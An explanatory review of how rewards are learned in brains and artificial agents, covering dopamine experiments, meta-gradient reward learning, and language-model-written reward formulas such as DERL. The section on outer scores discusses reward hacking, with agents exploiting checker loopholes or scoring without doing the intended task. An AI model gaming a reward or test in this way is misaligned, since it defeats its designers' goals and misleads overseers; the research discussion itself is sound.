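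An experimenter could check whether the reward itself had changed by giving the mouse an unexpected drop of water before and after a reversal. If only the mouse's beliefs about the odours have changed, its response to the water should stay the same. In Verharen and colleagues' sodium-depleted rats, by contrast, the dopamine response to the taste of salt itself changed from negative to positive.

### Does dopamine train the cortex?

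Hidden-state inference can explain fast changes in behaviour, but it doesn't explain how the brain learned to make the inference. Wang and colleagues propose that dopamine trained the prefrontal network to make it because doing so led to more reward. Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024) propose a different explanation in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*. In their model, the cortex learns about hidden states by trying to predict what it will observe next, and dopamine trains the basal ganglia to choose suitable actions in each state.

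Eighteen mice were trained on a version of the two-step task with an upper and a lower reward port. When one port was more likely to give a reward, the other was less likely to. The mice could have learned the value of each port separately or inferred which port was currently better. Their choices did not distinguish between these possibilities, but their dopamine activity did. After a reward at one port, the dopamine response was lower if the mouse reached the other port on the next trial, as expected if the mouse had inferred that the other port was worse.

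Blanco-Pozo and colleagues then activated or inhibited dopamine neurons when the mice learned whether they had won. This had no effect on later choices, although real rewards had a strong effect. They conclude that a reward can influence the next choice by indicating which port is currently better, without relying on the dopamine it triggers.

This result is compatible with the basic version of Wang and colleagues' theory, in which the network receives information about the reward directly and dopamine changes the weights only slowly. It fits less well with another version, in which dopamine also carries information about recent rewards to the network. Wang and colleagues used that version to explain why rats chose a lever less often after researchers blocked dopamine activity during rewards from that lever. The two animal experiments had different results, so dopamine may influence immediate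 choices in some tasks but not others.

Hattori and colleagues' experiment shows that plasticity in the orbitofrontal cortex matters but not what drives it, so it doesn't settle which account is right. Wang and colleagues predict that disrupting dopamine signals early in training would interfere with the development of model-based behaviour. This disruption could also impair behaviour in Blanco-Pozo and colleagues' model, because the basal ganglia would have trouble learning which actions to take. A better test would be to check whether the cortex still learned to track the hidden state.

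Inferred values may also help to train cached ones. If an animal can quickly infer that a place is valuable, its slower learning system could use that estimate as a target. The prediction error would then be:

δ = r + γV*(next state) − V(present state)

Here V is the cached value, and V* combines the cached value with the inferred one. The inferred value appears only in the target because the error is used to correct the cached value. In simulations, this method learned faster than ordinary temporal-difference learning. Including the inferred value in both the target and the estimate subtracted from it made learning slower than with the ordinary method.

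This could explain why dopamine often rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it already expects. Suppose the cached values are still zero, V* gives equal weight to both values, and the inferred values of the next three places are 0.73, 0.81 and 0.90. With γ at 0.9, the errors on entering those places are about 0.33, 0.36 and 0.41. As the cached values approach the inferred ones, the rise should disappear. In mice running between rewards on a track, the rise faded with long training and returned when the rewards changed places.

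Wang and colleagues' model doesn't include this kind of teaching, because the same network supplies both value estimates in the prediction error. But neither the model nor the proposal changes the reward function.

### Tuning a few parameters instead

Another objection is that a general-purpose network can learn to do almost anything, so its success may reveal little about the brain. Vriens, Horan and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *The reinforcement metalearner as a biologically plausible meta-learning framework*. They are responding to Binz, Dasgupta and Jagadish (2023), who advocate training networks on many tasks to model human thought in *Meta-learned models of cognition*. Vriens and colleagues object that such models can have up to billions of adjustable parameters and are hard to interpret or disprove.

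Some researchers prefer to start with a model based on known brain circuits and let it tune a few parameters, such as how strongly to respond to new information. In their model, the medial prefrontal cortex monitors the rate of reward. If the rate drops, it can trigger the release of more dopamine and norepinephrine, chemical messengers that help other parts of the brain work more effectively. This release carries a penalty, so the model learns when the extra reward outweighs it. The model can explain why people learn faster when conditions change often, and it predicts activity in particular brain areas.

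Adjusting a learning rate alone would not explain Lee and colleagues' results, however. In the two-odour example, a higher learning rate would make A's value fall faster but leave B's unchanged. The model would also need a component that represents how the odours are related. Vriens and colleagues' model can control separate components for particular tasks, but someone has to supply those components, whereas Wang and colleagues' network learned such relationships from experience.

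Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) reply to various critics in *Meta-learning*. They argue that the tasks a network trains on may matter more than its structure, citing a simple recurrent network that learned model-based behaviour without special machinery. They accept that structure matters too, and that adding components based on known mental processes could make the models more informative. Researchers can also test assumptions about experience by training networks on different sets of tasks and comparing the results.

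The complaint about billions of parameters applies less to Wang and colleagues' networks, most of which had only 48 recurrent units. Hattori and colleagues could also test the theory's predictions by blocking plasticity at different stages of learning. But Wang and colleagues looked for broad similarities with animal behaviour and did not fit their networks to detailed data. A recurrent network and a brain can produce similar learning curves in different ways, so experiments that intervene in the brain are stronger evidence for the theory than the simulations are.

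## Artificial agents that learn their own reward functions

Some artificial agents, unlike Wang and colleagues' networks, have an outer loop that changes the reward function itself. In the evolutionary simulations, this loop could evaluate a reward function only by testing it, which sometimes meant testing thousands. A neural network that computes the reward has too many parameters for this approach to work, so researchers needed a way to calculate whether to increase or decrease each one.

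### How a score can correct a reward

A reward function affects an agent's score indirectly, by changing what the agent learns and therefore how it behaves. A meta-gradient measures how much the score would change if a parameter of the reward function changed slightly. The chain rule from calculus gives this value by multiplying the effect of the parameter on what the agent learns by the effect of that learning on the score.

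Let θ be a parameter of the policy and η a parameter of the learned reward. One round of learning works as follows:

1. The policy takes a step of size α in the direction that increases the learned reward, which changes θ to θ′.
2. The agent acts with the new policy, and the outer loop measures the true score J.
3. The outer loop calculates dJ/dη = dJ/dθ′ × dθ′/dη.
4. The outer loop moves η a small step in the direction that increases J.

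Suppose the policy is a single number θ, the inner loop adjusts θ to increase ηθ, and the true score is −(θ′ − 1)², which is highest when θ′ is 1. Let θ start at 0, with η at 2 and α at 0.1. The slope of ηθ is η, so the policy moves to θ′ = 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, where the slope of the true score is −2(0.2 − 1) = 1.6. Raising η by 1 would have moved θ′ by a further 0.1, so the gradient of the true score with respect to η is 1.6 × 0.1 = 0.16.

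The gradient is positive, so a larger η would have brought the policy closer to its best value. If the outer loop adds 0.16 to η, the same step from θ = 0 reaches 0.216 instead of 0.2, and the true score rises from −0.64 to about −0.61. The inner loop never uses the true score, as Singh and colleagues' agents never observed their own fitness.

### From planning agents to learning agents

Sorg and colleagues used this idea in 2010 to improve the reward functions of agents that choose actions by planning. Each agent's reward was a weighted sum of features, such as eating a worm or returning to a place it had not visited recently. The planner scored each action by looking a few steps ahead, and chose higher-scoring actions more often.

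Raising a feature's weight by one raises a plan's score by the discounted amount of that feature the plan is expected to collect. The planner can therefore work out the effect of each weight while it plans. For example, if going left is expected to collect two units of the bonus for neglected places and going right only one, a higher weight on the bonus makes the agent more likely to go left. If going left then leads to a worm, the algorithm raises the weight.

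One test used a small version of the worm world, where an agent never needs to look more than six steps ahead. Agents that could plan only three to five steps ahead started with a reward for worms alone and improved it until they ate worms at the best possible rate. Agents that planned fewer than three steps ahead also improved, but stayed below that rate.

In another test, the agents' model left out the walls between the corridors. Learning took more than ten times as long, but the agents still reached the best rate. Their reward had a separate weight for every combination of observation and action, and Sorg and colleagues prove that a reward this flexible can make up for any error in the model. It can also replace planning, because an agent that doesn't look ahead favours whichever action has the highest immediate reward, so its reward function serves as a policy.

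These agents learned only the reward and, in some tests, a model. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) extended the method to agents that learn a policy. The policy learns from the game's score plus an intrinsic reward, while the network that produces the intrinsic reward learns from the score alone. If the intrinsic reward pushes the policy towards an action that leads to a higher score, the outer loop raises the intrinsic reward for that action.

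Strictly, the outer loop should measure the score in a fresh episode with the new policy. To save time, the researchers reused the old episode and gave more weight to actions that the new policy was more likely to take than the old one.

Agents with a learned reward did better than A2C, a standard learning algorithm, on all 15 Atari video games tested, and by more than 10 per cent on nine of them. They also did better on 13 of the games than agents that received a small constant bonus for staying alive. The comparison with A2C somewhat favours the new method, because the researchers tried up to 24 settings of its extra parameters for each game and reported the best, while A2C kept its default settings.

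A second experiment used five simulated bodies that had to learn to move, and gave the true reward only once every 20 steps. With the same settings for every body, adding the learned reward improved performance for four of them and worsened it for the fifth, a four-legged body called Ant. Policies trained on the learned reward alone did about as well as policies trained on both rewards in three cases, better in one and worse in one, so the learned reward contained most of the information the policy needed.

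### Rewards that remember a lifetime

In this method, the outer loop measures how one change to the policy affects the score within an episode. The reward is therefore not trained to encourage exploration whose benefits come several episodes later. The later system by Zheng and colleagues avoids this problem by scoring whole lifetimes. Its reward network is recurrent and receives the agent's full history, so it can give a different reward for the same event depending on what has already happened.

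In one small world, a hidden goal stayed in the same place for all 200 episodes of an agent's lifetime. The learned reward drew each new agent to places it had not visited. Once the agent found the goal, the reward encouraged it to stop exploring and keep returning there. Standard curiosity bonuses also encouraged exploration, but they continued to distract the agent after it had found the goal.

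Another world had three objects. In each lifetime, object A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The learned reward led agents to avoid B, try A and C once each, and then return to whichever was better. The agent's policy could not carry this information from one episode to the next, so the reward network had to store it.

The researchers then made A and C swap values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the reward network began to penalise the agent for choosing the object that was still better. This made the policy less fixed, and the agent adapted quickly when the swap came. In a harder version of the original task, the agent needed a key to open any of three boxes. Agents that learned from the true reward never opened a box, while agents with the learned reward came close to the best possible strategy.

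A recurrent meta-learner, the kind of network that Wang and colleagues compared with the prefrontal cortex, did better than agents trained on the learned reward when the agent stayed the same, because it had already learned how to move around.

The learned reward was more useful when the agent changed. Zheng and colleagues swapped the agent's left and right moves and its up and down moves, and in another test added diagonal moves. New agents could still learn from the reward because it depended on where they went, not on which action took them there. The reward also worked for agents that used Q-learning, though it had been trained with a different algorithm. The recurrent meta-learner did poorly when its actions were reversed, because the actions it had learned to choose now moved it the wrong way. All these results come from small grid worlds.

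### Capture the flag

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, tackled a much larger problem without a meta-gradient. Their agents played capture the flag in the video game *Quake III Arena*. Two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing, because a single result gave too little information about which of a player's roughly 4,500 actions had helped.

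The game awards points for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. Each agent had its own reward for each event and learned its policy from those rewards. From time to time, the outer loop compared two agents from a population of 30. If one seemed too unlikely to beat the other, it received a copy of the other's policy, rewards and learning settings. The outer loop then randomly raised or lowered some of the rewards and settings by 20 per cent. Winning was therefore the meta reward function, and the 13 rewards were useful only if they led to wins.

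The rewards changed over the 450,000 games of training. One agent at first gave itself a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later this reward shrank, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for losing a flag doubled. The agents also began to defend their base more often.

In a tournament with 40 experienced human players, teams of two agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than teams of two humans. The agents had faster reactions and better aim than people, but they still won more often than people even when the researchers reduced their aim to human accuracy. Agents that used the game's standard points as their reward levelled off below the standard of strong human players. The outer loop tuned the learning rate and other settings as well as the rewards, so the agents' success doesn't show how much the rewards contributed.

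These systems showed that an outer loop could improve a reward, first in small worlds and then in a complicated game. Some of the same researchers later built systems that learned the whole learning algorithm. Others began using language models to write reward functions as short programs.

### Learning the update rule instead

An outer loop can use the same calculation to change how an agent learns from a reward. In the example with one number, the policy's step is αη. Raising α by 1 would move θ′ by 2, so the gradient on α is 1.6 × 2 = 3.2. The outer loop could reach the best policy in a single step by raising α from 0.1 to 0.5, or by raising η from 2 to 10. Both changes give the same policy, so observing only the policy would not reveal whether the reward or the learning rule had changed.

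*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes an update rule that was trained only on toy problems but also worked reasonably well on Atari games. Five years later, a Google DeepMind team presented a much stronger rule in a system called DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025). In DiscoRL, a neural network receives an agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent should change. Many agents share this network while each learns in its own environment. An outer loop uses meta-gradients to adjust the network so that the agents perform better.

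The agents also make extra predictions that have no meaning at the start but acquire uses through the update rule during training. Some came to predict large rewards in the near future, and others came to predict how uncertain the agent's policy would be.

The researchers trained the first version of the rule on 57 Atari games, then used it on other sets of games without further changes. They trained a second version on two of those sets as well. They tested both on three games that were in neither version's training set, including the dungeon game *NetHack*. Across these benchmarks, DiscoRL beat the best existing algorithms or came close to them, and it improved as the researchers added more varied environments. DiscoRL can find a better way to pursue a reward, but each game still supplied the reward itself.

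### Rewards written as programs

A reward function encoded in a neural network is hard to interpret. Niekum's evolved programs avoided this problem, but random changes to a program usually make it worse. Language models can write sensible programs from the start. Eureka, which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, prompts a language model to write a reward function as code, trains an agent with it, and gives the results to the model, which then writes an improved version. The language model's parameters never change, so anything it learns about good rewards is in the text of its prompt.

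Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, train the language model too. Their system, DERL, has a small model with half a billion parameters, called the proposer, that writes reward functions. A larger language model learns to do a task from those rewards. Each round has four steps:

1. The proposer writes eight short formulas.
2. Each formula serves as the reward for training a separate copy of the larger model.
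3. The researchers measure how often each trained copy succeeds on validation tasks, which they have set aside from training.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the proposer more likely to write formulas like those that led to above-average success.

The proposer doesn't invent its formulas from nothing. It combines a few signals that the researchers supply, using ordinary arithmetic. For household tasks in a text-based simulation called ALFWorld, g₁ is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. The agent labels each action with a purpose, such as exploring or planning, and the other three signals measure how well its actions match their labels in the first, middle and last third of an attempt. One formula that the proposer wrote was:

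r = g₁ + g₂ × g₃ / 2 − g₄ / 3

If all three matching scores are 0.9, a successful attempt earns 1 + 0.405 − 0.3 = 1.105 and a failed one earns 0.105. Success still matters most, but the agent can also learn from failed attempts.

Cheng and colleagues compared DERL with a reward for success alone and with a simple average of the four signals. They also used ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments. One version of DERL finds a single reward, and another finds a sequence of rewards for different stages of training. The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents completed, averaged over four training runs:

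| Test tasks | Success only | Average of signals | DERL, single reward | DERL, sequence of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar | 76.6 | 88.1 | 91.0 | 91.8 |
| ALFWorld, new objects | 71.1 | 85.4 | 89.1 | 88.3 |
| ALFWorld, new kinds of task | 29.7 | 30.5 | 65.0 | 76.4 |
| ScienceWorld, familiar | 21.1 | 37.9 | 47.7 | 98.2 |
| ScienceWorld, new variants | 13.7 | 31.3 | 43.0 | 95.3 |
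| ScienceWorld, new kinds of task | 10.9 | 18.0 | 30.1 | 31.3 |

A single learned reward helped most clearly on new kinds of household task, where averaging the signals barely helped but a better combination of the same signals more than doubled the success rate. On familiar household tasks, the learned reward's advantage over the simple average was small enough that it could be due to chance. A sequence of rewards brought agents close to perfect on familiar science tasks but added almost nothing on new kinds.

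Mathematics left less room for improvement, because a correct answer is already a reliable signal. When the researchers added rewards for features such as neat formatting, accuracy rose by up to 3.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but fell by up to 4.2 points on the harder MATH problems. They think training for better formatting weakened the model's reasoning. DERL's rewards improved accuracy on both sets.

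### What the proposer learns

Any search that trains dozens of agents might find a good reward by luck. To check this, Cheng and colleagues ran seven rounds on GSM8K with three different proposers, each of which wrote eight formulas per round. The untrained proposer was DERL's small model with its parameters frozen. GPT-4o, a much larger model, saw the previous formulas and their scores, as in Eureka, but did not change its parameters. The table shows the percentage of test problems that the trained models answered correctly:

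| Proposer | Average in first round | Average in last round | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained small model | 76.1 | 74.8 | 76.5 |
| GPT-4o with feedback | 76.9 | 77.0 | 77.2 |
| DERL's trained small model | 75.1 | 78.3 | 79.2 |

Rewarding only correct answers gave 75.8 per cent. Only the trained proposer's formulas improved from the first round to the last, so the extra trials don't explain its success. The gain over GPT-4o was 2 percentage points on one set of problems, which supports training the proposer but doesn't show how Eureka itself would compare on the tasks it was built for.

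When the researchers made the formatting signal misleading by reversing its sign, the proposer learned to give it a negative weight, which cancelled the reversal. Removing any one of the three extra signals lowered the final result by at most 1.3 points.

A run on the household tasks shows what the proposer learned first. In the opening round, three of its eight formulas led to a validation score of 0. Some had unbalanced brackets and could not run. Another was:

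r = g₁ × (g₂ − 1) / 2 + (g₃ + 1) × (g₄ − 1) × 2 / 3

The signals range from 0 to 1, so g₂ − 1 is never positive, and completing the task can only lower the reward. An agent trained on this formula completed none of the validation tasks.

By the fourth round, every formula worked, and the average validation score had risen from 0.44 to 0.87. The best score rose only from 0.895 to 0.898, so the proposer in this run mostly learned to avoid writing bad rewards.

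DERL's scoring method helps to explain this. It subtracts the round's average from each score and divides by the spread of the scores. In the opening round, this gives about +1 for the formula that scored 0.895, +0.9 for one that scored 0.850 and −1 for those that scored 0. This pushes the proposer strongly away from failures but gives it very little information about which successful formula is best. Scores also vary by chance. In the fourth round, the proposer wrote the same formula three times, and it scored 0.875, 0.893 and 0.879. On GSM8K, though, the average formula in the last round did better than the best one from the untrained proposer, so the proposer learned more than how to avoid failures.

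DERL treats the reward formula and the agent's training as a black box and uses only the final score. It doesn't calculate a meta-gradient like the one in the example with η, despite the paper's original title. That calculation needs a reward with continuously adjustable parameters and a learning process short enough to trace backwards, but DERL's formula is a string of symbols, and training an agent on it takes hours. A later version of the paper renames the method Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning.

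### Short horizons and high costs

A meta-gradient can point the wrong way if it covers too few learning steps. In the earlier example, η was 2 and the gradient after one step was +0.16, so the outer loop raised η. If the agent instead takes ten steps with the same reward, the policy moves to 10 × 0.1 × 2 = 2, which overshoots the best value of 1. The slope of the true score there is −2, and raising η by 1 would move the policy by another 1, so the gradient is −2 and the outer loop should lower η. The best η for one step is 10, but an agent that used it for ten steps would end at θ = 10, with a true score of −81.

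To trace the effects of the reward through the agent's whole lifetime, the computer would have to work back through every policy change, and there can be thousands. Zheng and colleagues traced only a limited number of changes and trained a second network to estimate the score for the rest of the lifetime. This estimate was important in the world with three objects, where trying object A may lose points in that episode. An outer loop that counted only the episode would discourage trying A, even though the agent needs to find out what A is worth.

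Selection by results has a similar problem. The capture-the-flag system copied whichever agents were winning at the time, so it could discard a reward that would have produced better players later. Jaderberg and colleagues list this greediness as a limitation of the method. DERL trains agents for longer before evaluating a reward, but still not for as long as the reward will be used. For household tasks, the search trained each agent for 40 passes through the data, while the final agent trained for 100.

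Waiting longer to judge a reward takes more computing. DERL's search for a single reward takes as much computing as 40 to 128 shortened training runs. The version that searches for a sequence of rewards needs less because it divides training into stages, but it still takes about eight times as much computing as training one agent normally. Cheng and colleagues found that four formulas per round worked as well as eight on GSM8K, which would halve the computing. The capture-the-flag agents needed 1,920 games running in parallel, and DiscoRL needed hundreds of agents.

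The computing required is easier to justify if the result can be reused many times. New agents can use DiscoRL's update rule in games that played no part in its discovery, whereas DERL ran a separate search for each kind of task. It is hard to say which approach gives the best results for a given amount of computing. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes a severe lack of comparisons between methods.

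### When the outer score is wrong

Researchers often turn to learned rewards because an agent can collect a hand-written reward without doing what its designer wanted, a problem called reward hacking. An outer loop can correct this if its own score measures what the designer wants. In the mathematics experiments, a model could earn extra reward for formatting, but DERL scored each reward formula by the number of correct answers the model gave. Formulas that encouraged formatting at the expense of reasoning therefore scored badly.

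No higher loop corrects the outer score if it is wrong. Suppose the designer in the one-number example wants θ to be 1, but a faulty measurement gives the highest score when θ is 3. As the policy moves from 0 to 1, the measured score and the true score both rise, so training seems to be working. Beyond 1, the measured score keeps rising while the true score falls. At 3, the measured score is perfect but the true score is −4, down from −1 at the start, and a better outer loop would only reach this point sooner.

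The same thing could happen in a racing game that also gives points for hitting targets beside the track. If circling a few targets earns more points than finishing the race, an outer loop that maximises points will favour any reward that teaches agents to circle them.

Testing on new examples catches only some of these errors. In DERL, success on the validation tasks and on separate test tasks rose together, which is good evidence that the proposer had not just found rewards that suited the validation tasks. But both sets used the same definition of success, so if a program that checks answers has a loophole, an agent that exploits it will do well on both.

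Even winning is an imperfect score, because it depends on the opponents. The capture-the-flag agents learned to beat one another. Two professional game testers practised against a pair of them on a single complex map and studied the routes the agents usually took. After six hours, the testers could win consistently by avoiding those routes. On maps that changed every game, they won only 25 per cent of the time. Varied maps made the agents hard to exploit in general but did not remove the weakness.

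Cheng and colleagues recommend that people inspect the formulas before using them, which is much easier than inspecting a neural network. Inspection would catch the formula that penalised success. It is less reliable for formulas that look strange but work. One of the best formulas in the opening round of the household run was:

r = g₁ × (g₂ + 2g₃ / 3) + g₄ − 4(g₂ − 1) − 2

This formula always lowers the reward when the agent's early actions match their labels better, even though a better match was supposed to be a sign of good behaviour. A careful reader would probably have rejected the formula, yet the agent trained on it completed 89.5 per cent of the validation tasks. We can't tell from the formula alone whether the agent learned to do the tasks properly or found some other way to pass.

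## Whether brains learn new rewards or only new values

A researcher can find the part of an artificial agent's program that computes its reward. Nobody can do that with a brain, where the same behaviour could come from a new reward or from a new prediction about an old one. Researchers disagree about which one people acquire when they come to care about a career, a game or a picture labelled "Goal".

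### Innate rewards and learned thoughts

Steven Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, starts out almost blank and learns from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate and supplies the rewards that train the learning subsystem. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes complains that researchers who work on both brains and AI study how rewards change the learner but almost never study the reward function itself. Adam Marblestone defends a similar picture in the magazine Asterisk.

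An obvious difficulty is that genes cannot specify in advance what a person will learn to care about. Marblestone gives the example of feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist one admires. The steering subsystem has no concept of a scientist, so something must connect that concept to an innate reaction. Byrnes proposes that this happens as follows:

1. The cortex produces a thought, such as "I'm going to eat some sweets".
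2. Hundreds or thousands of learned circuits, called thought assessors, each predict one signal from the steering subsystem. One might predict a sweet taste and another might predict crying.
3. The steering subsystem combines these predictions with information about pain, hunger and so on. Its innate rules then produce an overall score, the valence.
4. A high valence strengthens the thought, which can then control behaviour. A low valence removes it, and the cortex produces another.
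5. Further signals from the steering subsystem train the assessors to predict better next time.

On this view, a new goal consists of a learned prediction and a plan. For example, a hungry person learns to assign a high valence to the thought of a particular café, then works out how to walk there.

One assessor predicts the valence itself. The steering subsystem normally uses this prediction but can replace it. In the salt experiment, this assessor would have given the lever a low score, because the lever had always led to something disgusting. Another assessor predicted the taste of salt, and in a sodium-depleted rat the innate circuits respond to that prediction with a high valence.

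An older experiment seems to contradict this account, as Byrnes acknowledges in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*. Rigoli (2025) describes one version in *On the origin of the reward function*. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then let some eat until full. When the lever no longer delivered food, the full rats pressed it as often as the hungry ones. They stopped only when pressing delivered food and they could find out what eating while full was like.

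If innate circuits scored the predicted taste of food by the body's present need, the full rats should have lost interest immediately. They may have relied on an outdated prediction, since they had only eaten this food while hungry. But the salt rats also had an outdated prediction, and it did not stop them. One difference is that the salt rats had learned about a cue, while the food rats had learned an action.

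Marblestone cites several findings in support of Byrnes. A 2023 study found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types lies in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had built many specialised rewards there. Another laboratory has identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and company attractive. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the region where flies learn associations.

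These findings make it plausible that animals have many innate rewards besides food and water. They don't rule out rewards of other kinds, and Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details". Marblestone interprets the zebra finch's memory of its tutor's song as something like a thought assessor, which the bird first learns and then uses to generate dopamine signals. If so, the bird is born with the instinct to copy a song but learns part of the machinery that computes the reward.

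### Goals as a source of reward

In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield note that the natural world doesn't award points as a video game does. The taste of an apple is only an observation, and the brain has to work out how good it is. Byrnes would accept this. They assume the setpoints for needs such as food and water are innate, but suggest that people learn others for things like financial security, moral worth and professional status. In their account, reward is how much closer an action brings a person to these setpoints overall, as in Keramati and Gutkin's formula for bodily needs.

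Suppose a student is 3 units short of a career goal and 4 units short of the social life they want. The straight-line distance to where they want to be is √(3² + 4²) = 5 units. An hour of study that closes the career gap by 1 unit reduces the distance to √(2² + 4²) = 4.47, for a reward of 0.53. An hour with friends that closes the social gap by 1 unit reduces it to √(3² + 3²) = 4.24, for a reward of 0.76. If the student gives up the career goal, that gap no longer counts, and the hour of study gives no reward.

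Juechems and Summerfield mention New York taxi drivers, who tended to go home once they had earned a certain amount, even on days when customers were plentiful. They also describe an experiment in which people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and earned money according to whichever animal they had fewer of. Someone with 2 lions and 6 elephants earned 2 units. Adding 3 lions would raise this to 5, while adding 3 elephants would leave it at 2.

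Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked how much each choice reduced the imbalance between the animals, regardless of their total number. Activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex tracked the size of the imbalance. We would expect this if the brain measures distance to a goal on several dimensions. But the participants earned money by keeping the numbers balanced, so a brain that valued only money would also have had reason to track the imbalance. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge that converting both animals into a single currency limits what the study can show.

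Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, go further and redefine reward as a signal that measures an agent's performance on its current goal. If one skier wants to find a friend and another wants to win a slalom race, reaching the same spot on the mountain can be a success for one and mean nothing to the other. Molinaro and Collins doubt that evolution could have supplied a separate reward for every pursuit, since people work hard at things like Sudoku that have little to do with survival. This idea underlies the third class of reward they later proposed.

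A defender of innate rewards could reply that evolution only needed to make a few general things rewarding, such as solving problems and winning approval. A Sudoku puzzle could then be attractive without a reward specific to Sudoku. Molinaro and Collins accept that the mechanisms for adjusting rewards probably evolved, and they list as an open question how the brain turns reaching a goal into a reward signal.

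Randall O'Reilly's theory lies between these positions. O'Reilly and colleagues presented the theory and a computer model in *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014). In *Unraveling the Mysteries of Motivation*, O'Reilly describes a goal as a pattern of activity spread over three frontal areas: the orbitofrontal cortex represents the desired outcome, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex holds a plan for reaching it, and the anterior cingulate cortex weighs the outcome against the effort.

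A later model simulates a rat called Emery in a maze with meat, water, sugar and vegetables in different places. Emery starts each run with two unmet needs, such as thirst and a lack of vitamins. The simulated frontal areas influence one another until they settle on a goal, which the model then keeps active. Progress towards that goal triggers bursts of dopamine. A previously neutral step can therefore act as a reward, but only because the goal ultimately serves one of Emery's needs. O'Reilly argues that human goals also rest on biological needs.

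According to the theory, people also value things differently when choosing a goal than when pursuing one. O'Reilly's evidence includes the common experience of putting off a tax return and then finding it wasn't so bad. This is weak evidence for two separate value functions, because people may simply overestimate how unpleasant the task will be.

### Rats that work for a light

Animal experiments on secondary rewards raise the same question in a simpler form. Rigoli argues that many theories of decision-making recognise only innate rewards and overlook acquired ones. In the main experiment Rigoli cites, by Parkinson and colleagues, rats learned that a visual cue, such as a light, came before sugar water. The researchers then gave them the sugar water together with a chemical that made them sick. Finally, the rats could press a lever that produced the cue but no sugar water. They pressed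 it, although they no longer had any reason to want the sugar water.

The rats certainly weren't planning to get sugar, and Rigoli concludes that they wanted the light for its own sake. But a temporal-difference learner with a fixed reward function would do the same. Suppose sugar is worth 1 and comes one step after the light, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The light acquires a cached value of 0.9, which doesn't change when the sugar becomes disgusting. A lever that turns on the light one step later is then worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, even though the reward for the light itself is zero.

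Rigoli anticipates the objection that a cached value is not a reward, and calls it too strict. The disagreement is partly about words. Rigoli uses "reward function" for the numbers that a planner attaches to outcomes, and a planner often has to stop before the end of a long chain of events. A chess program, for example, looks a few moves ahead and then scores the position it has reached with an estimated value. While the program is choosing a move, that estimate does the same job as a reward.

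If the light keeps appearing without sugar, a cached value would fade towards zero, but a light with its own reward would stay attractive. Rigoli reports that animals do eventually stop working for such cues, which suggests that the light had a cached value and not a reward. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a learned response that has faded in one place can return in another.

### Rewriting a changing reward as a fixed one

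The word "new" causes another problem. As with the rat's need for salt and the finch's memory of a song, we can rewrite any reward function that changes as a fixed function of a larger state, one that includes whatever the reward depends on. Suppose a person can press a left key to see a red picture or a right key to see a blue one, and an experimenter names one of the pictures as the goal. We could say that the person has one reward function when the goal is red and another when it is blue. Or we could say that they have a single function with two inputs:

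| Goal | Picture that appears | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | 1 |
| Red | Blue | 0 |
| Blue | Red | 0 |
| Blue | Blue | 1 |

In symbols, if r_g(s) is the reward for picture s under goal g, we can define

R(s, g) = r_g(s)

and R never changes. If the picture appears one step after the key press, the left key is worth 0.9 when the goal is red and 0 when it is blue, whichever description we use. As long as something else sets the goal, no experiment that only records choices can show that one description is right and the other wrong.

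Some robots work this way by design. *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types* gives simulated robots one reward rule for each type of goal, such as maintaining a certain state or avoiding one. The rules don't depend on the task, so the robots can learn to reach a new goal without a new rule.

Juechems and Summerfield find it reasonable to treat hunger as part of an agent's environment, but think this is harder to defend for moods and moral beliefs. For example, a hamburger may be less appealing to someone who is nervous about an exam, or to a committed vegetarian. The mathematics works equally well for these cases because its variables can describe either the world or the mind. But they object that the description is unnatural, and it could still be a poor guide to how the brain works.

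The two descriptions differ if the learner can choose its own goal. Suppose the left key always produces the red picture, but the right key produces the blue one half the time. With blue as the goal, the right key is worth 0.45. A learner that tries to accumulate R should change its goal to red and press the left key, which is then worth 0.9. A learner that judges every plan by its current goal of blue would give that plan a value of 0, because it never leads to blue. The rewritten version must therefore also specify how the learner evaluates a change of goal.

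People seem to switch to easier goals less readily than a learner accumulating R would. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, by Holton, Niv and Jill O'Reilly, reviews evidence that people become strongly attached to goals they have chosen. They may do so because they judge the alternatives by their current goal. But Holton and colleagues suggest that stubbornness saves mental effort, protects a goal from distractions and keeps people motivated when no tangible reward is near, and people might persist for those reasons instead.

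### What the brain stores, and where

The rewriting is always possible in theory, but it doesn't explain how a brain computes the reward. A table like the one above would need a million entries to cover every pair of 1,000 pictures, and it would have no entry for a picture the person had never seen. McDougle and colleagues' volunteers learned from images they had only just seen, so they can't have been using a table. A rule that gives a reward whenever the outcome matches the goal would need only one comparison and a memory of the current goal.

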